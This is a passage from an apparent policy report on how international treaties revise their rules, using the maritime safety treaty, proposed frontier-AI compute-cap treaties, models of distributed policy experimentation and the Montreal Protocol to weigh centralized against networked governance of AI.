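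Under a framework treaty, governments first agree on principles and institutions, then negotiate protocols with specific obligations as they learn more. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed no binding emissions cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that the ozone layer was thinning slowly and at a fairly steady rate, while AI progress is fast and exponential. Finke therefore wants limits on AI to apply from the first stage, leaving only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

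A sunset clause forces a decision by a fixed date, but the decision may be a bad one. The New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons could be extended only once, by up to five years, and the two governments agreed to extend it only days before it would have lapsed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. Review clauses are safer but weaker, because they only oblige members to meet. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had a review conference every five years. According to Scher and colleagues, its members have never amended it but have adapted it through agreements at those conferences.

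Emergency powers let an official change a rule for a limited period, and they can cut the time needed to decide on the change and bring it into force to almost nothing. The difficulty comes when the period ends and the members have to confirm a change that some of them never wanted.

### Ship safety before and after tacit acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has used both explicit and tacit acceptance for the same kind of rule. Its main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), covers matters such as ship construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member governments had formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force. The number of acceptances required also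 rose as more governments joined.

The organization's rules on oil pollution had the same problem. In October 1971, governments agreed to limit the size of tankers' cargo tanks so that a damaged ship would spill less. i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* still lists the change as "not yet in force". Governments eventually replaced the whole treaty with a new one.

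The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance for its technical chapters. Under its Article VIII, governments adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority and set a deadline for objections, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the members object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the deadline for every member that has not objected. The shortest possible time from adoption to entry into force is therefore about 18 months.

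The following dates come from the page *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* in the legal database i-law. The intervals are approximate where only the month of adoption is known.

| Rule change | Procedure | Adopted | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on oil tank size | Explicit acceptance | October 1971 | Never | None |
| SOLAS 1974 itself | Ratification | November 1974 | May 1980 | 67 months |
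| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | May 2004 | July 2006 | 25 months |
| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | June 2015 | July 2017 | 25 months |
| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | May 2016 | January 2020 | 43 months |
| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | November 2016 | January 2020 | 37 months |
| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | June 2017 | January 2020 | 30 months |
| SOLAS amendments | Tacit acceptance | May 2018 | January 2020 | 19 months |

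Tacit acceptance gave amendments a known starting date, whereas earlier ones had never taken effect. But governments first had to ratify the new procedure under the old rules, which took five and a half years. An AI treaty would face the same delay before anyone could use its revision clauses, even if they were excellent.

The intervals since then vary mainly because the IMO collects SOLAS amendments and brings them into force together every few years, which spares shipyards and owners a constant stream of new rules. The amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect more than three and a half years later, though the treaty would have allowed less than half that time. The IMO can move faster when its members want it to. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002. The rules took effect in July 2004, just under 19 months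 after adoption and nearly three years after the attacks. In AI, nearly three years would span several generations of models.

This before-and-after comparison is more informative than most comparisons between regimes because the organization and the subject stayed the same. It supports tacit acceptance more clearly than centralization. The IMO was no less central in 1966 than in 1981, yet its amendments stalled under the first procedure and went through under the second, as one would expect if design matters more than structure. The dates also don't show whether ships comply. Each country enforces the rules on ships that fly its flag, and some registries attract owners by being lenient. Port inspectors partly compensate by detaining foreign ships that fall short.

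The blocking rule would be awkward to copy for AI. It counts tonnage, which gives the countries with the most ships a larger say, and the obvious equivalent would be computing power. The United States has so much computing power that it could probably block any amendment by itself.

### Revision clauses in proposed AI treaties

Several draft treaties would limit how much computation developers may use to train a model. A fixed limit becomes laxer over time because developers keep finding ways to get a more capable model from the same computation, so these treaties need a way to change their limits quickly. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have the parties hold a review conference at least once a year, partly to discuss developments in AI. That is frequent for a treaty, but a limit could still be a year out of date before the parties discussed it.

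Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go into much more detail. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. That is roughly a quarter of what they estimate DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. A technical body could test models trained within these limits, and the results would inform decisions about whether to change the limits. The same body would watch for new ways to make existing models more capable, since a better prompting method could make a permitted model dangerous without further training.

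An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, oversees the technical body. The body can revise definitions and methods, but either country can veto the change. If waiting would create a security risk, the body's director-general can change a training limit immediately. The change lasts 30 days and then needs the council's approval. On paper, one alarming test could lead to a new limit for every developer in the member states within days, while changing a maritime rule takes at least 18 months.

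The draft's weak point is that a new rule lapses after 30 days without consensus, whereas the maritime system treats silence as acceptance. Scher and colleagues defend the consensus requirement because it makes the limits hard to relax under short-term pressure. But it also lets either country undo a tightening after a month, perhaps because its own developers would suffer most. The speed of revision then depends again on the reluctant member, which is the problem a central authority was supposed to solve.

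Amendments to the treaty itself take effect once the council agrees on them. Other parties may only make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues explain that the agreement can respond best if few parties have to consent to changes. In an earlier version, *Article III* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a conference of all the parties revised the annexes on the council's recommendation. The later design is probably faster, but it narrows the range of governments whose experience must count.

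Finke asks how such a treaty should loosen its limits once AI becomes safer. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed lists conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization works out the conditions under which developers could safely use more computation. These conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the parties must agree to them. If they cannot agree, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. Finke would not let the organization decide alone because its conditions could be too lax or too strict. If unanimous agreement is unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose consent is enough.

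This schedule is slow for a technology that changes quickly. If researchers solved the main safety problems in the second year, the limits could still stay in place for three more years. But the plan gives the organization time to observe how the limits affect safety research, which should improve the eventual conditions.

Members could leave much sooner than they could revise the rules. Finke would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events, so that members can respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data center so far took to complete. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to give up its large clusters of AI chips or make them permanently unusable. Easy exit makes governments more willing to join, but in a weakest-link problem one departure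 can undo the protection.

### Would states grant such powers?

The obvious objection is that governments will not give an international body so much authority. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Cihon and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a trade-off between breadth and depth. A treaty with strict rules attracts fewer members, so one that everybody joins tends to require little of them. They expect the trade-off to be especially hard in AI because the leading states may be the most averse to global regulation.

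In July 2026, 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China had proposed the organization only a year earlier, so founding an international body need not take a decade. But the organization's stated aim is to promote cooperation and governance, which is much easier for countries to accept than a power to limit what their companies may build.

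Finke replies that willingness depends on fear. Governments that saw nuclear war as an unacceptable danger submitted to international inspections they would once have found intolerable, and they might do the same if they came to see AI that way. But those inspections mainly bind states without nuclear weapons, which weakens the precedent. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals, they checked on each other directly. A frontier AI regime has to bind the leaders in AI above all, and the nuclear record suggests that leading states accept limits more readily than a rule-maker above them.

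The draft by Scher and colleagues allows for this by giving the two leading powers a veto and letting each verify compliance independently. They also say that it centralizes only the functions that have to be central. These terms make American and Chinese consent easier to imagine. But the veto would also mean that the body could impose a revised rule on every member except the United States and China, whose developers matter most.

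Supporters could also let governments opt out of individual amendments, as the maritime treaty does. Opting out does limited damage at sea because a ship that doesn't meet the amended standard still has to enter other countries' ports. The closest equivalent in AI is access to advanced chips, which Scher and colleagues would deny to countries outside the agreement. This gives the regime leverage over reluctant states as long as frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues concede that new development methods could weaken their agreement, and a method that needed far fewer chips would weaken this part most.

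## Mathematical models and laboratory experiments on distributed search

Economists and organization theorists have used equations, computer simulations and online games with human players to compare many searchers with one. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions, and a small hypothetical example shows which assumptions matter most.

### Ten trials or one

Ten jurisdictions each test one new rule in the first year, for example ten different ways of checking AI models before release. Each rule has a 0.2 chance of working, independently of the others. In each of the next two years, every jurisdiction still without a working rule has a 0.3 chance of copying one, if any jurisdiction has found one.

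A jurisdiction's own rule works with probability 0.2. If it fails, at least one of the other nine rules must work, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.866. The jurisdiction must then copy it within two years, which has a probability of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Average coverage after three years is therefore

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.866 × 0.51 = 0.553

or about 55 percent. The chance that all ten jurisdictions end up with a working rule is far smaller. If there were always something to copy, each would succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.51 = 0.608, and all ten would succeed with probability 0.608¹⁰. From this we have to subtract the cases in which every test failed and there was nothing to copy:

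0.608¹⁰ − 0.408¹⁰ = 0.007

A central body instead tries one rule a year and makes the first one that works binding on everybody. Its chance of finding one in three years is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. In a third arrangement, the ten jurisdictions run their tests in parallel, and a central body then makes a working rule binding on all of them. This succeeds unless all ten tests fail, so the probability of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

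| Arrangement | Average coverage after three years | Chance that all ten have a working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ten trials, voluntary copying | 55% | 0.7% |
| One central trial a year | 49% | 49% |
| Ten trials, then a binding rule | 89% | 89% |

Average coverage is slightly higher in the network than under the center that runs one trial a year, but the center is about seventy times as likely to cover everyone, which is what matters in a weakest-link problem.

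The 0.7 percent is low mainly because copying is slow. For the network to match the center's 49 percent, the annual copying rate would have to rise from 30 to about 73 percent. At 30 percent, the network would need eight years of copying to reach 49 percent, and by then a center still trying one rule a year would have reached 87 percent. The example also disadvantages the network by assuming that a jurisdiction whose first rule fails never tests another. If every jurisdiction that has not found or copied a working rule tests a new one each year, average coverage rises to 73 percent, but the chance of full coverage is still only about 5 percent.

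The 89 percent figure depends on the jurisdictions testing ten different rules. If they borrow from each other's drafts and test only five, it falls to 67 percent, and with three it is no better than the center's 49 percent. The figure also depends on the central body choosing a rule and getting everyone to comply within two years. The maritime procedure takes at least about 18 months from adoption to entry into force, which would leave six months for everything else.

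Officials also have to distinguish working rules from failing ones. Suppose they wrongly approve one failing rule in ten. A rule then looks successful with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A central body that picks at random among the successful-looking rules would impose a working rule on everyone 69 percent of the time and a failing one more than a quarter of the time. In the network, the same mistake would affect only the jurisdictions that made or copied it.

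Finally, the example treats failed trials as harmless. On average, eight of the ten first-year rules fail. If each failure had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurt everyone, the ten trials would have an almost 8 percent chance of causing at least one, compared with about 2 percent for the center's one-at-a-time trials. But this comparison assumes that the center tries each rule in only one place. If it applies each trial rule to all ten jurisdictions, its average of two failures would result in twenty cases of a jurisdiction living under a failed rule, compared with eight in the network. Parallel trials are therefore more dangerous if a single failure can hurt everyone, but safer if the damage stays where the rule applies.

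### Waiting for somebody else's results

The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country. *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman, 2007) identifies this remark as the source of the common belief that decentralization encourages governments to experiment. The earlier example assumed that all ten governments would experiment, but testing a rule costs money and may embarrass the government that tries it, while the results benefit everyone who can read them.

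In the same example, a jurisdiction is more tempted to wait for others to run tests when successful rules spread more easily. A test raises an isolated jurisdiction's chance of having a working rule by 20 percentage points. If nine others also run tests but copying is slow, a jurisdiction's own test adds 11 points, from 44 to 55 percent. If a central body instead makes any successful rule binding on everyone, the test adds less than 3 points, from 87 to 89 percent. Central adoption thus gives the best results but also gives each member the least reason to run a test. If seven of the ten wait, the chance of success drops from 89 to 49 percent.

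Susan Rose-Ackerman's 1980 article was the first formal analysis of this problem. She showed that free-riding gives politicians who want to stay in office less incentive to try new policies, as Callander and Harstad recount in *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2013). In her model, voters reward politicians for doing better than their neighbors, but the politicians do not respond strategically to one another.

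*Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) models two regions that each choose, in two successive periods, between a familiar policy with a known payoff and an experimental one with an uncertain payoff. Because the regions' payoffs are correlated, both regions learn something from an experiment in the first period about how the policy will do in the second. Local policymakers consider only their own region, while a central policymaker counts the benefit to both but has to use the same policy in both.

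The central policymaker experiments more than the local ones if and only if the correlation exceeds a positive threshold. When regions are alike, one experiment is informative for all of them, and each local government has more to gain by waiting for its neighbor to experiment. Adding regions lowers the threshold because it strengthens both effects. The result changes if there are several untested policies. Local governments may then choose different experiments, since each learns more from trying something new than from repeating its neighbor's test, whereas the center can still try only one policy at a time.

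Applied to AI, the result suggests that a center is most useful for evaluating models that developers sell in much the same form everywhere, because a weakness found in one country probably exists in the others. Rules on AI in hiring or schools depend more on local law and institutions. But Strumpf measures how much governments experiment, not how good their eventual rules are, and a center can also experiment too much. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a center applies one policy everywhere. Strumpf defends this assumption by arguing that local governments often have protected powers, that voters resent getting the less promising experiment, and that a center may struggle to evaluate several trials at once. A center that could overcome these obstacles would have the advantages of both centralized and decentralized experimentation.

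Strumpf also describes a remedy much like a penalty default. A planner taxes any government that does not experiment in the first period while its neighbor does, and gives the money to that neighbor. If it is best for both to experiment and the tax is high enough, both do and neither pays the tax. As with other penalty defaults, someone must have the power to impose it.

Central politicians also have their own motives. Cai and Treisman, in a later article that Callander and Harstad summarize, consider candidates for national office who need to assemble a winning majority. These candidates may choose experiments that please their coalition over those from which the country would learn most.

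### Dispersing power first and concentrating it later

Governments decide what to test as well as whether to test, and Callander and Harstad (2015) model both decisions. Two districts first choose a type of policy, such as how redistributive or market-friendly a health reform should be. Each then decides whether to develop its policy at a cost k. Development succeeds with probability p, and success raises the policy's value by 1. After both districts see the results, each keeps its own policy or adopts the other's.

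Suppose p is 1/3 and k is 1/4. A district on its own would experiment, because its expected gain of 1/3 exceeds the cost of 1/4. If an identical neighbor is already experimenting, the district's own success is useful only when the neighbor fails, which lowers its expected gain to 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. This is less than 1/4, so the district waits.

Districts with different preferences have another reason to experiment, because copying means living with a policy that suits them less well. If D is the extra cost of using the neighbor's policy instead of its own, a district will experiment alongside its neighbor when

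p(1 − p) + p²D ≥ k

The second term covers the case in which both succeed and the district can keep the version it prefers. Districts can also raise D on purpose. Callander and Harstad show that each of two fairly similar districts will choose a policy that is less useful to the other, and also less attractive to itself, so that the other has to run its own experiment. For example, a country might test an AI auditing rule so closely tied to its own courts that no other country could easily copy it. Both districts would be better off if each tested the policy it liked best, but neither can commit to doing so. The members of a network can therefore run many varied experiments and learn little from them.

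Callander and Harstad then add what they call a "clumsy" central government. It has no say over the experiments. After the results are in, a median voter whose preferences nobody knew in advance picks one of the two policies for both districts. If only one succeeded, the voter picks that one. Otherwise each has an even chance of selection, provided that the districts' policies lie equally far from the center. The condition for experimenting becomes

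p(1 − p) + (p/2)D ≥ k

The only change is that p/2 replaces p², and p/2 is larger whenever p is below one half. If success is unlikely, the center may well impose a neighbor's failed policy on a district that does nothing, so the district has more reason to produce a success of its own. In the numerical case, D must be at least 1/4 without the center but only 1/6 with it. The districts then need less artificial distance between their policies and may even move toward the middle to win over the voter. Callander and Harstad compare this to a tournament in which the loser has to adopt the winner's policy.

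If success is likely, the center weakens the incentive to experiment, because it may discard a district's success in favor of its neighbor's. Even when p is below one half, the center does not always help. With the numbers above and a loss that grows with the square of the distance between policies, it helps only districts whose ideal policies are between 0.24 and 0.35 apart. Districts closer than that need not experiment at the same time, and districts further apart lose too much from a common policy.

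This is the strongest theoretical support for parallel trials followed by central adoption, but two extensions of the model have opposite implications for AI. With n districts, leaving the final choice to them is always better if n is at least 1/p. The ten-jurisdiction example meets this condition, since 1/0.2 is 5. When many districts are experimenting, a district that succeeds will probably not be the only one, and it can expect the center to discard its success. But if districts benefit enough from having the same policy, central choice is always better. A weakest-link problem is an extreme case of such a benefit. Callander and Harstad prove the two results separately, so we can't infer from their model which arrangement is better when there are many jurisdictions and a large benefit from uniformity.

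They find that payments can help. If a district has to pay its neighbor for a policy it copies, and somebody sets the price correctly, the districts experiment as they should without a center. Making copying harder can also help, since a district that cannot easily use its neighbor's result has to produce its own. This complicates the case for full openness among AI testing institutes. Publishing every result speeds up copying but gives institutes less reason to run the next test, unless somebody pays for that test or requires it.

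The model also doesn't let the losing district opt out of the common rule. A state can stay out of an international treaty or leave it, and the prospect of a common rule gives it little reason to experiment if it can ignore the rule later. The model also runs the process only once. Callander and Harstad expect districts to stop experimenting after an issue has moved to the center, which is fine if conditions are stable. If conditions change, they conjecture, the center will have to hand the issue back to the districts periodically to restart the competition. For frontier AI, it might have to do so every year or two.

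### When members agree too soon

Requiring everyone to follow the best rule found so far also removes differences that the center could learn from. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) used a computer simulation to study this trade-off between exploration (trying new possibilities) and exploitation (making better use of known ones).

Reality in the simulation consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. An organization has 50 members, who start with random beliefs about these facts, and a shared code, comparable to a central rulebook, which is initially blank. In each period, members whose beliefs differ from the code may adopt the code's version. At the same time, the code may shift toward the majority view among members whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Eventually the members' beliefs and the code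 become identical, including some errors, and learning stops.

The organization ended up knowing most when the code learned quickly from members who were slow to adopt it. Slow members stay different for longer, so the code has more to learn from them. Members who adopt the code quickly benefit from having slow ones around, but the slow ones get nothing in return, so no member has an obvious reason to volunteer to be slow. For a regime, this suggests that immediate compliance reduces learning if members also stop trying alternatives. A central body could limit this loss by letting a few jurisdictions test other rules under supervision while everyone else complies.

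March then gave each fact a 2 percent chance of changing each period. The code's knowledge first rose, then fell to the level of chance, because the members had come to agree and could no longer correct it. Replacing about 10 percent of the members with newcomers each period prevented this, even though the newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced. The danger is probably smaller for real regulators, because they can notice from incident reports that an old rule has stopped working, whereas nobody in the simulation observes reality directly.

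A second model in the same article concerns competition. When many organizations compete to come first, greater variability helps an organization even if its average performance falls somewhat, so independent projects may beat a coordinated effort. When the aim is to avoid coming last, variability hurts. A regime looking for one excellent testing method therefore benefits from variety among its members, but that variety is harmful if the laxest member can cause a disaster.

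The benefit of parallel search also depends on how hard the problem is. Kollman, Miller and Page (2000), in *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, modeled a federation whose units search in parallel and combine what they find. The benefit first grew and then shrank as good policies became harder to find. A single searcher can handle an easy problem, and on a very hard one the units probably find little worth combining. Strumpf points out that in an earlier version of the model, each government follows a prescribed learning rule, so none can choose to wait for the others.

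### Slow links and fast links

Researchers picture a search problem as a landscape in which each point is a possible solution and its height is the payoff. A smooth landscape has one peak, which anyone who keeps climbing will reach, while a rugged one has many, so a climber can get stuck on a low one. In an efficient network, only a few links separate any two members, so results spread quickly. Members can share their results continuously or only occasionally.

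In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, the working paper behind a 2007 article, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents who copy more successful ones. The networks they compared included one in which every agent could see all the others and a lattice in which agents saw only their neighbors. On a complex problem, efficient networks did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because their members quickly settled on the first good solution while those in a poorly connected network kept searching in different places and eventually found a better one.

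Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, tested the idea on people in 256 online experiments. Groups of 16, each connected in one of eight networks, searched for good solutions to a complex problem and saw some of each other's results. As expected, people did better searching together than alone, but efficient networks did better even on a landscape that should have favored slow ones. Mason and Watts attribute this to how players chose between exploring and copying, which depended on the network and on strategic considerations. People evidently copied less uniformly than the simulated agents. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, a 2026 study that gives the same task to AI agents, concludes that enough diversity survived for fast communication to help.

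Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed that both results can be right by simulating ten networks and varying whom the agents copied. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of this research, groups do best when either the network or the copying rule spreads ideas quickly and the other spreads them slowly. An efficient network works well when members follow the majority, because a new idea takes longer to win over a majority than to attract members who copy whoever is currently performing best. Members who copy the best performer do better in a slow network.

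An experiment with professionals supported Lazer and Friedman. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 competitions in which data scientists worked on difficult statistical modeling problems. Groups with less efficient networks consistently found better solutions. The participants adopted only solutions that beat their own, so they behaved more like the simulated agents than Mason and Watts's players did.

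How members use each other's results also matters. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) describes a model in which agents with different skills can copy each other's solutions or work on one together. Networks that spread information slowly did better when agents mostly copied, and densely connected networks did better when they mostly collaborated. This suggests that AI testing institutes that only adopt each other's protocols should be wary of agreeing too early, while those that jointly investigate a failed test have more to gain from frequent contact.

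Groups can get some of both advantages through timing. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* describes work in which networks that gradually became denser could beat any fixed network, because members explored on their own before pooling their findings. The 2026 study with AI agents cites an experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which intermittent communication could outperform constant contact for a similar reason. *Multidisciplinary learning through collective performance favors decentralization* (Meluso and Hébert-Dufresne, 2023) found a related pattern across 34 tasks. Teams with fewer interactions were better at innovating, and teams with more were better at refining their work, though the effects were modest. For densely connected groups, *Copy or collaborate?* instead recommends collaborating first and copying later.

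A central hub can also help. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* reports gains from centralized communication only in networks whose links carry information both ways, not in one-way networks with a core and a periphery. This supports a secretariat that listens to its members as well as advising them, as experimentalist governance requires. The experiments don't show whether a center with power over its members would help, because nobody in them could impose a solution on anyone else.

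Players in the experiments find out within moments whether a solution is better, which helps every kind of learning. A government may need years to learn whether a safety rule prevented any harm. When evidence about a rule is this slow and noisy, copying quickly is riskier than in the laboratory, because the government that seems to be doing best may only have been lucky.

### Learning or coincidence

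Researchers know who copied whom in a simulation, but an outside observer of real governments sees only that similar rules appeared one after another. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, examined whether such a sequence is evidence of learning. Governments in their model choose among policies, knowing each policy's ideological position but not its benefits. In one variant they learn only from their own experience, and in the other they also learn from each other's experiments.

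The two variants produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for policies spreading between governments could have come from governments acting independently. In the ten-jurisdiction example, if no jurisdiction copies another and each one without a working rule tests a new one every year, the average share with a working rule still rises from 20 percent in the first year to 36 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. If the working rules looked alike because the problem has only one sensible solution, an observer could easily mistake these jurisdictions for a network that was learning.

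Adam (2015), who used simulation to follow up this criticism, reports that most empirical researchers still conclude that governments influence each other's policies. Volden and colleagues do not deny this. They suggest that researchers use the differences between the two variants of their model to distinguish learning from coincidence. A series of similar AI laws is therefore weak evidence that a network works. Stronger evidence would be a government dropping a rule after it failed elsewhere, before it failed the same way at home.

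## How five international regimes revised their rules

Governments in real regimes, unlike the players in these experiments, have to accept a new rule and then obey it. We have dates for most stages of this process in five international regimes, which cover the ozone layer, money laundering, civil aviation, chemical weapons and nuclear inspections. We can use these dates to see where each revision was delayed. Comparing the average speed of networked and centralized regimes would not tell us much, because all five combine a central body with some kind of network.

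### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life on earth from ultraviolet light. De Búrca and colleagues recount in their 2013 article that US sales of aerosol cans fell by a quarter in 1975, and that federal agencies soon banned most CFC sprays. Attempts to win an international ban failed for the next decade. European producers suspected, wrongly, that their American competitors already had substitutes and wanted a commercial advantage. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, after scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and the United States seemed ready to restrict trade on its own. The protocol took effect in January 1989, more than 14 years after the first warning. Few other countries had followed the US example in that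 time, which supports the view that good rules spread slowly when adoption is voluntary.

The first revision of the Montreal Protocol came much sooner. In March 1988, a panel of more than 100 scientists organized by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern latitudes. The 1987 rules would only have halved CFC use by the end of the century. In London in June 1990, the parties decided to end it by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the date for richer countries forward to January 1996, according to the Global Atmosphere Division's *Summary of Revisions to the Montreal Protocol* (1993). Production of halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, had to stop in January 1994, 13 months after the meeting.

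The treaty makes such revisions routine. Article 6 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires the parties to reassess their control measures at least every four years, so they don't have to agree each time to reopen the rules. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report.

Committees for individual sectors, such as solvents and refrigerants, do much of the technical work. They determine whether users of a banned chemical could switch to something else. A committee that refuses a government's request for an exemption must give detailed reasons and explain how to meet the requirement. Only users, regulators and standard setters can be members, which limits the influence of chemical producers, but producers take part in plant visits and pilot projects.

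De Búrca and colleagues describe several discoveries by these committees. The solvents committee learned that the telephone company AT&T and a small firm had developed a harmless cleaner for circuit boards from terpenes, a group of chemicals that the large producers had ignored. On a site visit, experts saw a German machine that soldered in a controlled atmosphere, so the parts needed much less cleaning. Companies bought the machine and exchanged reports on how to improve it. The halons committee found that firefighters could greatly reduce emissions by testing their equipment without releasing the gas. These are good examples of learning from peers, but they don't show how much longer a central laboratory would have taken to find the same solutions.

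Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and a fund financed by richer countries covered their extra costs. During the 1990s, the fund began requiring each recipient to set up a national ozone office and prepare a plan for every sector. CFC use in developing countries was due to end in 2010, fourteen years after it ended in richer ones.

### Adjustments and amendments

The parties can revise the treaty in two ways. The first, an "adjustment," changes the timetable or the limit for a chemical the treaty already covers. Governments must receive the proposal six months before the meeting and must try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, normally six months after the UN notifies them. Parties do not ratify it and, unlike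 under the maritime procedure of tacit acceptance, cannot opt out.

Adding a new chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the parties that ratify it. The London meeting adopted both adjustments and an amendment. The adjustments took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990), but the amendment did not take effect until 10 August 1992 (InforMEA, *The amendment to the Montreal Protocol agreed by the Second Meeting*, 1990). The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* gives the date for the Copenhagen adjustments, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives the date for those adopted in Vienna in 1995.

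| Meeting | Procedure | Adopted | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Adjustment | June 1990 | March 1991 | 8 months |
| London | Amendment | June 1990 | August 1992 | 25 months |
| Copenhagen | Adjustment | November 1992 | September 1993 | 10 months |
| Vienna | Adjustment | December 1995 | August 1996 | 8 months |
| Kigali | Amendment | October 2016 | January 2019 | 26 months |

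Even these figures understate the difference, because an adjustment applies to all parties as soon as it takes effect. The London Amendment now has 197 parties, but only a small share of them had joined when it took effect.

Article 2(10) of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to use the ordinary amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, its framework treaty, to add new substances. De Búrca and colleagues call this procedure "light" in their 2014 article, but the treaty text does not support that description. Even bromochloromethane, a single, little-used chemical, needed an amendment in 1999. The procedure is light in one respect, since the Kigali Amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, but it then applied only to the countries that had ratified it. The ozone regime therefore revises old rules much more easily than it extends them to new problems.

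A chemical has to go through the slow procedure only once. Carbon tetrachloride, for example, entered the treaty through the London Amendment, and two years later the parties could bring its end date forward by adjustment. Under the treaty, countries that stay out of an amendment are non-parties for the chemical it covers, so other members have to restrict trade in it with them.

### The slow correction on HFCs

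The parties used the slower procedure, amendment, for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the substitutes that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment to phase down HFCs, and the Ozone Secretariat circulated it to the other parties. The parties considered the proposal that year but did not agree on it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks.

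For several years the opponents prevented detailed negotiations. According to IISD (2011), a research institute that follows the talks, India, China, Argentina and others kept the proposals out of a contact group, a smaller meeting where delegates work on a text. A year later, IISD reported that India, China, Brazil and Cuba considered HFCs outside the treaty's scope because HFCs do not destroy ozone. Micronesia's delegate replied that the treaty had caused the growth in HFCs by phasing out their predecessors. By 2015, a contact group had begun to meet, and India had submitted its own amendment proposal, one of four listed by the Climate and Clean Air Coalition.

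The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on 15 October 2016. HFC use was then growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate, it would have roughly doubled or more during the seven years of talks. The limits began in 2019 for richer countries and in 2024 for most developing ones, and the rest have until 2028. Worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023, 14 years after the first proposal. The treaty allows members to go further than it requires, and stricter or earlier national and European rules probably caused some of the turnaround.

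By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Ten years after its adoption, it still did not cover every party, whereas an adjustment does from the start. The next tightening should be faster, because the parties can now change the HFC limits by adjustment.

Formal coverage is also weak evidence of what factories do, and this regime still has trouble with the detection stage after nearly four decades. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a continuing gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists find in the atmosphere. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on strengthening the treaty's institutions.

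### Why both sides claim the ozone treaty

Supporters of networks can point to the committees and the tiny secretariat, which mostly passes on information. The law professors Abram and Antonia Chayes had expected this kind of treaty to need a strong central staff to interpret information and manage compliance. De Búrca and colleagues reply in the 2013 article that the regime adapted well without one. They add that a hierarchy learns about bad rules only from subordinates, who would rather report that they are complying.

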